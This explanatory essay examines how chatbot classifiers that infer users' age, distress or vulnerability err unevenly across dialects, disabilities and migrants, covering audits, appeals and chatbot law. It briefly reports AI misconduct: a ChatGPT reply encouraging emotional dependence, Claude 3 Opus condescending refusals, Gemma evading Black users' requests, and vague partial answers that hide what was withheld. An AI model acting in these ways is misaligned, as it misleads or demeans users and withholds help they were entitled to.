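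When a state is rare, even careful reviewers can make enough mistakes to produce misleading audit results. Suppose clinicians read conversations from 100,000 users, of whom 150 are planning suicide. They recognise all 150 but also mislabel 1% of the others, which is almost 1,000 people. A perfect classifier would flag only the 150, so judged against the clinicians' labels, it would appear to miss 87% of the people in danger. A second, independent review of everyone labelled as being in danger would remove many of these mistakes, unless both reviewers misread the same dialect in the same way.

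Experts can also disagree with each other more about one group's messages than another's. Three psychiatrists decided which of the Youth AI Safety Institute's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, but the institute did not calculate how often they agreed, so readers can't tell from its results how many of the "missed" prompts were borderline.

Reviewers who know a dialect can still disagree with each other. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, annotators fluent in AAVE were split between "no sadness" and "strong sadness" on 26 of the AAVE-dense tweets. Only four of the other tweets had such a split, partly because they usually had more annotators and so fewer ties. The researchers counted evenly split tweets as sad, so a model that detected no sadness in one was marked as wrong even though a fluent annotator had found none either. This rule could account for some of the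 extra misses for sadness in AAVE.

An auditor can reduce the effect of annotator disagreement by using the same number of annotators for each group and calculating the error rates twice. The first calculation counts a message as distressed if any annotator thought so, and the second only if all of them did. A gap between groups that appears in both calculations does not depend on how disputed messages are counted.

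### Groups that nobody has recorded

Companies seldom know which users speak AAVE, learned English as adults or are autistic, and the law may restrict what data they can collect about this. Dialect density can serve as a proxy for speaking AAVE, but there is no comparable score for autism or most other disabilities. Guessing a disability from someone's writing would also be the kind of inference the audit is meant to check.

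Volunteers who describe themselves are a better source. A few thousand people could tell an independent auditor their dialect, first language and disabilities, and the auditor could then run their conversations through the company's classifier without passing on those details. This would be enough to compare false alarm rates, but not how often the classifier misses suicidal planning, because at the usual base rate only three or four of 2,300 volunteers would be planning suicide.

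People also belong to several groups at once. A classifier might work well for most AAVE speakers and most autistic people but badly for autistic people who speak AAVE. Checking every combination leaves few people in each, so even a large difference may not be statistically significant. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared companion chatbots' responses to older and younger users, and its two groups for Character.AI had only 15 and 17 members. Character.AI's rate of giving one type of response differed between them by an estimated 30 percentage points, but the difference was not marked as statistically significant.

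Checking many groups also produces chance findings. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and the classifier treats everyone equally, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by 20, but then telling a 1% false alarm rate from a 2% rate takes about 4,400 people per group instead of 2,300. An auditor with limited money would do better to choose a few groups in advance, based on earlier evidence, and to treat any other gaps as reasons for a follow-up test.

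### Learning only from people who appeal

Once a classifier is in use, the easiest mistakes for a company to find are those that users report. Suppose it wrongly flags 2,000 of 100,000 adults in one group and 4,000 of 100,000 in another. If 40% of those wrongly flagged in the first group appeal but only 15% in the second, the company will receive 800 appeals from the first group and 600 from the second. Judging by these appeals, it would conclude that the second group has fewer false alarms, when it has twice as many.

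Appeals provide even less information about misses. A teenager whom ChatGPT mistakes for an adult has no reason to appeal, and someone whose distress went unnoticed may not know that the system checks for it.

ChatGPT's age checks are likely to produce this kind of one-sided data. According to OpenAI's help page, the age settings don't offer verification to accounts the system already considers adult. Most people who verify their age through the settings will therefore already be in teen mode, and few will be teenagers the system has missed. OpenAI also stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it, so it can't use later predictions for that account to check whether the classifier has improved.

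A company can correct for this by choosing accounts at random, including some it has not flagged, and offering their owners a reward for verifying their age. Some owners would still refuse, but the company could compare refusal rates between groups and estimate how much refusals might distort the results. For distress, it could compare the classifier's scores with self-reports from a random sample of users.

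### Do the proposed fixes work?

The quickest fix is to give each group its own threshold. Whether this works depends on what is wrong with the scores, as the bell-curve model from the discussion of missed distress shows. With a threshold of 1.5, the imaginary classifier had a false-alarm rate of 7% and a miss rate of 16% in a group whose style did not affect its scores.

If a group's style adds 0.5 to everyone's score, raising that group's threshold to 2 brings false alarms back to 7% and misses back to 16%. In the group whose distress was harder to detect, lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces misses from 50% to 16% but increases false alarms from 7% to 31%. No threshold can restore both rates in that group, because the scores don't separate distressed people from the rest well enough.

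Separate thresholds also require data on each user's group when the system makes the decision. If it has to infer the group from a few messages, it will apply the wrong threshold to some users.

Retraining can improve the scores themselves. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes how the company reduced its text filter's bias about demographic groups. It created sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with either a group, such as Latinos, or an object, such as a black blanket. The sentences about groups are hateful and those about objects are harmless, so the filter had to learn from the whole sentence.

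Adding 69,000 of these examples to an earlier version raised its average score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that summarises precision across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Fairness and accuracy therefore improved together, although OpenAI wrote only that the examples reduced bias "to some degree". The examples also concerned the groups people mention, not the dialects they write in.

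The evidence on dialect is less encouraging. Latimer, the version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training on community texts, barely narrowed the gap in false alarms for anger. It narrowed the gap more for disgust, for which false alarms were 2.3 times as common in AAVE as in General American English, compared with 2.9 times for GPT-4o-mini. For missed joy, the ratio fell from 4 to 3.5. Latimer performed slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini overall. Retraining can also reduce misses but increase false alarms, as it did for Black participants in the study of depression interviews.

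Annotators from the affected community could improve both the training data and the audit. Dorn and colleagues found that the better models generally agreed more with annotators who didn't speak AAVE than with those who did, as one would expect if non-speakers had labelled most of the models' training data. But the researchers did not train a model on the AAVE speakers' labels, so they can't show how much this would help.

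The researchers did try a smaller version, giving chat models three labelled tweets that outsiders had misunderstood, with explanations by AAVE speakers, before asking about new tweets. Overall performance fell slightly. Three examples are a weak test of what thousands of labels could do, and the researchers reported the effect on overall performance, not on the gap between dialects. Still, a company shouldn't expect to fix a dialect problem by adding a few explanations to a model's instructions.

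### What developers publish

On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card shows how much a company can disclose about a sensitive classifier. This classifier judges images and doesn't estimate anything about the user, but it raises the same question of whether some children get less protection than others.

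*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that its main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore two and a half to four times as high as for the other groups. By the same formula as before, about 54 images per group would be enough to detect even the smallest of these gaps.

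The overall results would not have revealed the gap, because a classifier that worked badly for one group could still produce them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. An image it flagged would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool. Reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. A classifier for something rare can therefore have high precision if people act only on its highest scores.

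OpenAI was able to measure missed cases because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which handles reports of abuse in the United States, gave it controlled access to data from past cases. Nobody had to screen huge numbers of ordinary images to find confirmed cases. A crisis line or hospital could similarly supply conversations with people in distress who had consented to share them. This collection would leave out people who never sought help, so it could not replace a random sample.

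Rodriguez and colleagues give OpenAI credit for publishing the gap and expect it to investigate the cause. They note that other classifier developers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products are better or worse. Companies worry that disclosure will bring criticism or legal liability, but secrecy also stops others from working around a weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* points out that an organisation that knows where its classifier does badly can send those cases to human reviewers.

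OpenAI has published nothing comparable about age prediction. Its help page says only that the system "is not perfect". The 12% miss rate became public through the press, and Keegan's account doesn't break it down by group. The Decoder put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million, so that rate would affect about 12 million of them. No false alarm rate is public, but with roughly 900 million adult users, each percentage point would mean about nine million adults wrongly flagged as minors.

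Outsiders could measure some of those false alarms. ChatGPT's account settings now show whether the system treats a user as under or over 18. An auditor could recruit adults and ask each to report their dialect, first language, disabilities and the age category shown in their settings. About 430 adults per group would be enough to tell a 5% false alarm rate from a 10% rate.

The auditor would need to recruit people without mentioning age prediction, since adults annoyed at being in teen mode would be especially keen to take part. The auditor would also need to ask whether participants had verified their age, because an adult who had left teen mode that way would otherwise look like someone the system had never misjudged.

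## What a wrong restriction costs and what could repair it

When ChatGPT wrongly classifies an adult as a teenager, the account stays open but some topics become harder to discuss. If Anthropic makes the same mistake, it closes the account. The lasting harm depends largely on whether the person can prove they are an adult, which some people will find much harder than others.

### From flag to appeal on ChatGPT

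Suppose a 29-year-old woman is finishing high school at night and has used the adult version of ChatGPT for a year. An updated age prediction then moves her into ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI emails her and prompts her in ChatGPT to verify her age, but its help page mentions no warning before the move. By contrast, OpenAI tells teenagers who are turning 18 about a week before it removes their protections, according to its page *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

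In teen mode, ChatGPT is more cautious about gore, dangerous viral challenges, extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. OpenAI's list in January also included depictions of self-harm. The current help page omits them, although OpenAI said the mode had extra protections around self-harm when it launched in August. The woman may notice the study features first. If she asks for the answer to an algebra problem, ChatGPT may send her to Study Mode, which uses guiding questions. It will also remind her to take breaks.

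A 29-year-old mistaken for a teenager can't switch off the content filter herself. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes it as a setting that adults control and teenagers can't turn off, though a linked parent may be able to turn it off for them. The mother of a real 15-year-old may therefore be able to remove a restriction that the 29-year-old can't.

To remove the teen protections, the woman has to verify her age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on her country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. The ID must show her full name, date of birth and a clear photo, though she may cover the ID number. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. If she passes, the protections are removed after a short delay. If she fails, they may stay, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify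 my age?* explains that after too many failed attempts she has to contact support.

Some adults may not be offered age verification at all. In January, OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the under-18 version would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. The help page now opens with a notice that verification "varies by account" and that a bug in the mobile apps shows the option to people who can't use it. Adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version. Everyone else has to check whether the option is available, and OpenAI doesn't explain which accounts it excludes or why. An adult whose new account starts in the under-18 version could be excluded.

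Depending on where they live, users may also have the right to object by email to OpenAI's use of their personal data in age prediction. Otherwise, the only way to stop the predictions is to verify with Persona, so users who dislike being profiled have to hand over a selfie or an ID.

### Closed accounts at Anthropic

After disabling an account, Anthropic emails the user a link to Yoti, the company that handles its age checks. The user can take a selfie for an age estimate, photograph an ID, or share proof of age from Yoti's app. Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked the user's age, and Anthropic learns only whether the user passed. This may expose less data than OpenAI's process, but the user has no access to Claude in the meantime.

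Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also describes a general appeal form. Users have to log in with the banned account to reach it, and Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Banned users can export their data, but Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation.

Neither route helps when the wrong age comes from an app store. Anthropic can't change that information, so it sends the user to Apple or Google. If a parent entered the wrong birth year when setting up a family account, the adult child may have to ask the parent to correct it.

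### How many adults

Nobody has published how often OpenAI or Anthropic mistakes adults for minors. The evidence that this happens on ChatGPT is mainly complaints. TechRadar reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in teen mode and quoted angry Reddit users, one of whom called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies". These complaints show that the error occurs, but not how often, because many misjudged adults may never post about it or even notice.

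The 12% figure in the press is the rate of the opposite error, mistaking minors for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reported that this rate applied "at times", so it has probably varied.

A 12% miss rate is compatible with very different false alarm rates. In the bell-curve model used earlier for distress, the false alarm rate is 9% if the average scores of minors and adults are 2.5 standard deviations apart, and 1% if they are 3.5 apart. Among roughly 900 million adult users, about 80 million would be mistaken for minors in the first case and about nine million in the second.

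### Who finds appeal hardest

A selfie is the easiest way to appeal for most people, but it works badly for adults who look young. Suppose a program's age estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of three years, and a user passes with an estimate of 18 or more. Almost every 35-year-old will pass, but about 25% of 20-year-olds will fail. If the program also underestimates one group's ages by an average of two years, half of that group's 20-year-olds will fail. A company that requires an estimate of at least 21, to keep out 17-year-olds who look older, will turn away 63% of 20-year-olds even in a group whose ages the program estimates correctly on average.

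These numbers are invented, but such programs do make unequal errors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six of them in 2024 and found that their accuracy varied with sex and region of birth, and that errors were usually larger for women. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how often its selfie checks fail for different groups.

People who fail the selfie check need an ID. In *Help with age verification*, a May post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, Seamus (2026), who has low vision, wrote that Anthropic had paused his Claude account two days earlier because of signs that a child had used it. Yoti couldn't estimate his age from his face, and he was still waiting for his first ID. He had 28 days left to verify and was afraid of losing his chats and everything Claude had stored about him.

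Seamus got back in around 22 November, more than six months later. By then he had a state ID, but he had to frame it in a camera he could barely see through. Aligning his face wasn't accessible either, although Yoti offered a test in which he repeated three words his phone could read aloud. He then needed a second device to scan a code and used his school laptop, where he had expected Claude to be blocked. He doesn't mention his age, so the flag in May could have been correct. A blind adult would have faced the same obstacles, which support disability advocates' worry about age verification.

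Persona's examples of accepted documents include residency permits and US-style employment authorisation cards, which should help migrants. But the options vary by country, and someone whose only proof of status is a letter without a photo can't use that letter. Others may have a valid document but be afraid to upload it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) points out that ID and face checks give companies a lot of sensitive information, which smaller chatbot companies may be tempted to use for advertising. There seem to be no figures on how many migrants fail or avoid these checks.

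Unequal appeals can make unequal flags worse. The share of adults who stay restricted is

lasting restriction rate = false alarm rate × (1 − share who appeal × share of appeals that succeed)

Suppose a system wrongly restricts 5% of the adults in one group. If 80% of them appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed, 1.4% of the group's adults stay restricted. In a second group, the system wrongly restricts 10% of adults, but only 60% of them appeal and 70% of those appeals succeed, perhaps because fewer people have a suitable ID. That leaves 5.8% restricted. The second group has twice the rate of false alarms but about four times the rate of lasting restrictions. Many migrants write in a second language, so if a classifier misread that style, migrants without a suitable ID could be both more likely to need an appeal and less likely to win it.

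### The cost of milder treatment

A wrong inference may just give the user a worse answer, and most will not close an account or change its mode. When Gemma evaded requests from users who stated a Black identity, those users could have asked again, though this would have taken some time and irritated them. The condescending refusals that Claude 3 Opus gave to people described as less educated were worse, because they both withheld the answer and insulted the user. Users get no notice of either kind of treatment and no form for appealing it.

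A needless crisis message takes a few seconds to ignore, but a service as large as ChatGPT could send many of them. If its system wrongly flagged 1% of a billion weekly users, about ten million people would see one each week. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, 1.5 million of the same billion users would show signs of suicidal planning. A nurse or novelist who often writes about death for work could be interrupted constantly.

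Alerts to other people are much more serious. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes alerts sent to someone an adult user has chosen. The alert leaves out the conversation but reveals that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, which may be what the user most wanted to keep private. Trained staff review each alert, but OpenAI admits that it "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". A friend who receives a mistaken alert may worry for weeks, and the user can't take back what it revealed.

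People may also change how they write to avoid being flagged. Someone might stop writing "this deadline is killing me", switch from AAVE to standard English, or add friendly phrases that don't come naturally to them. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's age prediction occasionally uses language analysis. OpenAI's own published lists don't include it, but a worried user can't rule it out. No study seems to have measured how many people adjust their writing for this reason. Trying to avoid a flag would give autistic people one more reason to hide their autistic traits, a habit that research has linked to anxiety and depression.

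Self-censorship would also hurt the people these systems are meant to protect. If someone in danger learns which phrases trigger an alert and avoids them, the classifier will miss that person, and the assistant will have less information to use in its reply.

### The cost of a miss

The worst outcome of a miss is a preventable death, and no false alarm on a chatbot is likely to do as much harm. Fowler counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide. These are allegations, and a missed flag is only one way a chatbot could contribute. But the lawsuits show why a company might accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

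Mistaking a teenager for an adult usually does less immediate damage, but the error can last for years. The teenager keeps access to the adult version's role play and diet content, and their parents get none of the extra notifications they could otherwise receive. The harm from age errors also depends on what the adult version offers. OpenAI planned to let adults generate erotica but postponed this indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Decoder. If the company introduces it, every teenager mistaken for an adult could get access, and every adult mistaken for a teenager would lose more than they do today.

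Teenagers misclassified as adults have no good way to appeal either. If ChatGPT is about to remove protections from someone under 18, the teenager can verify their age to keep them. A parent can't do this for them, so a mother who learns that ChatGPT now classifies her 15-year-old as an adult has to persuade the child to ask for more restrictions.

Some of this harm would remain even if the system flagged everyone correctly. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of teen mode, a tester wrote that her other friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much. ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The account was already in teen mode, where OpenAI's rules forbid encouraging emotional dependence. The share of replies to crisis prompts that referred the user to a specific medical or mental-health professional also fell, from 68% before the launch to 58% after it. A company that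 counts each correct flag as harm prevented will therefore overestimate the benefit of flagging more people.

### Partial answers

One proposed repair is to make restrictions less unpleasant. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate chatbot responses to requests that could be harmless or harmful. Each participant received eight requests, with a motive to imagine for each. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Participants rated each response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration, producing 3,840 sets of ratings.

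The responses ranged from a flat refusal ("I can't answer that") to a full answer. The three in between were a refusal with reasons, a refusal with an offer of related information, and what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, which gives general information without the details needed to act on it. People liked full answers best, followed by partial compliance, which lowered their positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. How well the response matched their expectations mattered far more than the motive they had been given.

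Companies may be training their models away from partial compliance, the option people preferred. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely complied partially with malicious requests, and reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest.

However, partial compliance may be appealing partly because it hides the restriction. The study defines a partially compliant response as "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no statement that anything has been left out. Zheng and colleagues call this an illusion of compliance. The participants reacted to a single response in a role play, with nothing at stake, but a real user who asks about a drug interaction may believe the vague answer is complete and act on it. A wrongly flagged user who doesn't know an answer has been cut also has no reason to appeal.

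Vague answers would suit some people especially badly. The autistic man with the bus question got a vague answer, which made him ask again more insistently and look more distressed. The study's participants were all in the United States, and the researchers didn't balance the sample by demographic group, so the average preference may not hold for people who communicate very literally.

An assistant could instead give the general information, say what it has left out and why, and link to the age check. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this combination, but their participants rated refusals with reasons as somewhat more transparent than refusals that only redirected them, so honesty about the restriction might not lose the assistant much goodwill.

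### Adding support and asking first

In many cases, it is better to add help without removing anything. Anthropic's crisis banner shows helplines from a network covering more than 170 countries while the user continues the conversation. OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations is also mild. According to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), only the sensitive parts go to another model, so a user flagged by mistake still gets an answer.

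A model can be supportive without refusing many ordinary questions. In Anthropic's tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk and refused only 0.075% of harmless ones on subjects such as suicide prevention research. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic used synthetic single requests and didn't report results for different dialects, so the low refusal rate may not hold for everyone.

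The longer tests also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions. A question burdens the user less than a restriction does, and it helps most when the evidence is weak. Suppose that 1,000 users each have a 2% chance of being in danger, and that 20 of them are. If the system restricts all 1,000, it makes 980 false alarms. If it asks first, perhaps 900 of the 980 who are safe will give a convincing answer, but so will eight of the 20 in danger. Restricting only the rest then produces 80 false alarms and misses eight people in danger.

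Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a miss is. If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, asking first cuts the total harm from 980 to 480, and it stays the better policy unless about 18 of the 20 people in danger hid the danger. The system could also show a helpline to all 1,000 people, so the eight who denied being in danger could use it later.

Asking first helps people whose style the model misreads only if the model interprets their answer correctly. A system that misread "I'm good, just talking mess" may also misread the reply, so the question should be simple and need only a yes or no.

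### Showing users what the system has inferred

ChatGPT's settings show whether an account counts as under or over 18, but not how confident the system is or what the prediction is based on. Users can't edit the result. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents TalkTuner, a prototype dashboard that appears beside the conversation. It shows the chatbot's current estimate of several facts about the user, such as gender, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%.

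Users can correct an estimate by pinning a different value. If the chatbot has guessed that a man is a woman, he can pin "male", which sets the confidence to 100%. The chatbot then rewrites its answer, and the dashboard marks it as changed. He can compare the two versions to see how much the guess affected what he was told. This is close to a matched-pair test that users can run on their own conversations, and it could reveal inferences that leave no flag for an outside auditor to find.

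Whether users should be able to correct an inference without proof depends on who would gain from a false correction. Someone who falsely claims a university education gets, at worst, an explanation that is too difficult, so the assistant can accept that correction at once. If a single click could change "under 18" to "adult", many teenagers would click it, so some proof of age is hard to avoid.

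Estimates of distress are harder to display. A user who sees "suicide risk: 64%" next to a message about a bad day may find it frightening or insulting, and someone in real danger may learn what to avoid writing. A question such as "It sounds like you might be thinking about hurting yourself. Did I get that right?" conveys the same inference more gently and gives the user the same chance to correct it. A dashboard would also have to show the model's less likely guesses somewhere. TalkTuner displays only the top estimate for each attribute by default, so a user wouldn't see that the model was nearly as confident in another estimate.

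### Settings that users choose

Some protections don't require inferring a user's age or whether they are vulnerable. For example, an adult who wants less graphic content can turn on ChatGPT's filter. This doesn't restore all the protections of teen mode, but that may be an advantage for an adult.

Trusted Contact combines the user's choice of contact with the system's inference about risk. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the system later detects a serious risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. The system can still be wrong, but the user has agreed to the alerts in advance and is warned before one goes out. The user also chooses who gets them, so someone with an abusive partner can name a sister instead.

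Many people who need a setting like Trusted Contact may never turn it on. OpenAI could get more people to use it by offering it to every new adult user, without having to estimate anyone's distress.

### What an appeal can undo

An appeal works best when the restriction is visible, recent and reversible. Once the 29-year-old passes Persona's check, she gets the adult version back and OpenAI stops predicting her age. She has mainly lost time, unless she needed a restricted answer while waiting.

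Even if she passes the check, she has had to show her face or ID to a company she didn't choose. Deleting the images soon afterwards reduces the privacy risk, and processing them on her own phone would reduce it further. Discord processes selfies for facial age estimates on the user's device, so they go to neither Discord nor its verification companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer the same option, although it wouldn't help people whose faces the program misjudges.

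Closing an account is reversible only if the company keeps the data and the person can eventually prove their age. Seamus's deadline passed in early June, but he could still use Yoti's check in November. Anthropic could make late verification a rule by keeping flagged accounts for a year and letting people without ID request a human review. When the evidence is weak, it could also ask for verification before closing the account, as OpenAI in effect does by leaving people in teen mode.

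An alert is different because the harm is done once someone has read it. OpenAI can send a correction to a parent or friend, but it can't restore the user's privacy or prevent an abusive parent from acting on the message. That is a strong reason to put the human review and the question to the user before the alert. But these steps shouldn't hold it up indefinitely, since a delay can do equally irreversible harm to someone who is in danger.

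Appeals help least when users don't know they have been restricted. Someone who gets a vague or simplified answer because the chat model underestimated them doesn't see a decision to contest, and neither does someone whose distress the system overlooked. For these errors, the company has to find them itself or let users see what the model has inferred.

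## What discrimination, privacy and AI law require

An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly places in teen mode can appeal only in the ways OpenAI offers. The law could give that person stronger rights, but most new chatbot laws push companies to flag more users. Several US states now require chatbot companies to protect minors and respond to people in crisis. Privacy law, especially in Europe, limits what companies may infer about someone's health and what they may decide by software alone. Discrimination law can make a company liable for a rule that applies equally to everyone but harms one group more than others.

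### Duties to protect minors and people in crisis

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 US states with chatbot laws in June 2026. Such laws generally govern services designed for companionship, according to *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026* (Inside Privacy, 2026), so they may not cover general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) suggests that California's and Washington's definitions may include general assistants because they depend on what a chatbot can do. Oregon's narrower definition covers only systems that simulate a relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue.

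The laws also differ in how much a company has to find out about its users.

| Law | How the company identifies minors | What it must do about a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Acts on what it knows | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service |
| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | Acts on what it knows or has reason to believe | Detect thoughts of suicide or self-harm, refer the user, and intervene further if they continue |
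| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Acts on what it knows, or on whether the chatbot targets minors | Identify signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders, and refer the user |
| California SB 1119, main duties from July 2027 | Uses an age signal from the device, or protects every user as a child | For a child in imminent danger, alert a parent or offer a direct line to a helpline |
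| UK Online Safety Act | Verifies or estimates age if the Act covers the service and the service allows the most harmful content | No general duty to detect distress |

California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025) has special rules only for users the operator "knows" are minors. For example, the operator must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. The statute doesn't require age checks, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights listed it among the laws that make them necessary. It may discourage inference, because a company that never estimates ages will know of fewer minors. It is also unclear whether a company "knows" that a user is a minor when its model gives a score of 0.7.

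Oregon's phrase "has reason to believe" removes some of that incentive. Gluck expects the phrase to oblige companies to act on behavioural or contextual cues. Communication style could be one of those cues, so a company worried about liability has a reason to use it.

In September 2026, California took a different approach with SB 1119, which lets an operator use an age signal from the user's device or give every user the protections meant for children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025.

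The second option avoids guessing, but by default it limits users to one hour per session and two hours per day, and switches off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations. The operator can't change these settings until it has actual knowledge that the user isn't a child. I doubt a company would choose this option for a general assistant that many adults use all day.

The device signal comes from California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which starts in January 2027 and has just been amended (text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856*, 2026). Someone who sets up a phone or computer will enter the main user's age or birth date, and the operating system will pass an age band to apps. The law doesn't require proof of age. App developers must treat the signal as the primary indicator of a user's age unless they have "clear and convincing" information of their own that it is wrong.

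This rule could limit age prediction. In American courts, "clear and convincing" evidence makes a fact highly probable, which is a higher bar than a score slightly above one half. The statute's examples cover age information that an account holder has shared, not estimates from topics or login times. A user's statement "I'm 13" may well meet the standard, but a user's slang probably doesn't. A company could still argue that it may add teen protections for someone the law considers an adult, and no court has ruled on this yet.

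If an operator can't determine a user's age from the signal, SB 1119 applies a standard in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001*, which requires the operator to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". This comes close to treating unknown users as children. SB 1119 may also leave a gap in protections for known minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards them, and that deletion could take effect on 1 January, as most new California laws do, but the main replacements don't start until July 2027.

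New York has gone further towards checking every user's age. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that a law signed in October will prohibit a dozen companion features for under-18s from 1 January, including flattery and claims to have emotions. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) says the bill requires age assurance before a company offers certain features. The law firm Fox Rothschild contrasts this with most companion laws, which protect minors only if the operator knows or has reason to believe they are minors.

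The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft combined an actual-knowledge standard with age checks for all users. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* has separate sections on rulemaking and on determining who is a minor, so regulations may settle how much age checking is enough.

### What the crisis rules leave out

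SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The statute limits these reports to that total and descriptions of the company's protocols, so they won't reveal unequal errors. If a classifier began to raise twice as many false alarms for AAVE speakers, the report would show only a somewhat higher total number of referrals.

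Under SB 1119, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a helpline. This is less demanding than Lecher's description, which said operators will have to alert parents. The operator can't notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, and it has to tell the child about any alert. This exception could protect the 14-year-old with an abusive father whom the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers played, if the company knew about the abuse.

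An operator that alerts a parent must also keep, for at least three years, conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm. A false alarm could therefore lead the operator to keep a private conversation that the child would want deleted.

SB 1119 addresses discrimination only against children. Operators have to assess whether a child's use of the chatbot could lead to unlawful discrimination, and larger companies will need independent audits of their compliance. The assessment doesn't cover an adult whom the system mistakes for a child. The statute also doesn't require error rates broken down by dialect, language or disability.

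Lawsuits add to the pressure to avoid missing vulnerable users. In October 2026, eight states filed lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). No comparable group of lawsuits concerns adults placed in teen mode.

### The UK Online Safety Act

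The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates search engines, pornography providers and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if it provides one of these services, for example by searching several websites. The Act may therefore not cover a private conversation with an assistant that doesn't search the web. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but those duties don't by themselves require age checks.

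A user-to-user service that allows pornography or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders has to use "highly effective" age verification or age estimation to keep children away from that content. Asking users to state their age isn't enough. Ofcom's guidance sets four criteria: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Fairness means avoiding or minimising bias and discriminatory outcomes. A company that relied on style cues to estimate age would therefore need evidence that they work for second-language writers as well as for everyone else. Ofcom's examples of suitable methods include photo ID and facial age estimation, but not inference from conversations.

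The UK's Online Safety Act doesn't require a company to estimate whether an individual is suicidal. Ofcom does recommend that large search services show crisis information in response to searches about suicide. This recommendation depends on the content of the search, so a service can give the same help to everyone who makes that search.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that detected a user's loneliness and used it to sell them expensive gifts could meet all of these conditions.

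Detecting loneliness in order to suggest a helpline would normally meet only one of these conditions, that the person is vulnerable. Protective inference therefore mostly falls outside the ban. Good intentions aren't a complete defence, though, because a harmful effect can be enough. If a company used distress flags to keep people talking and this made their condition worse, calling the feature supportive wouldn't exempt it from the ban.

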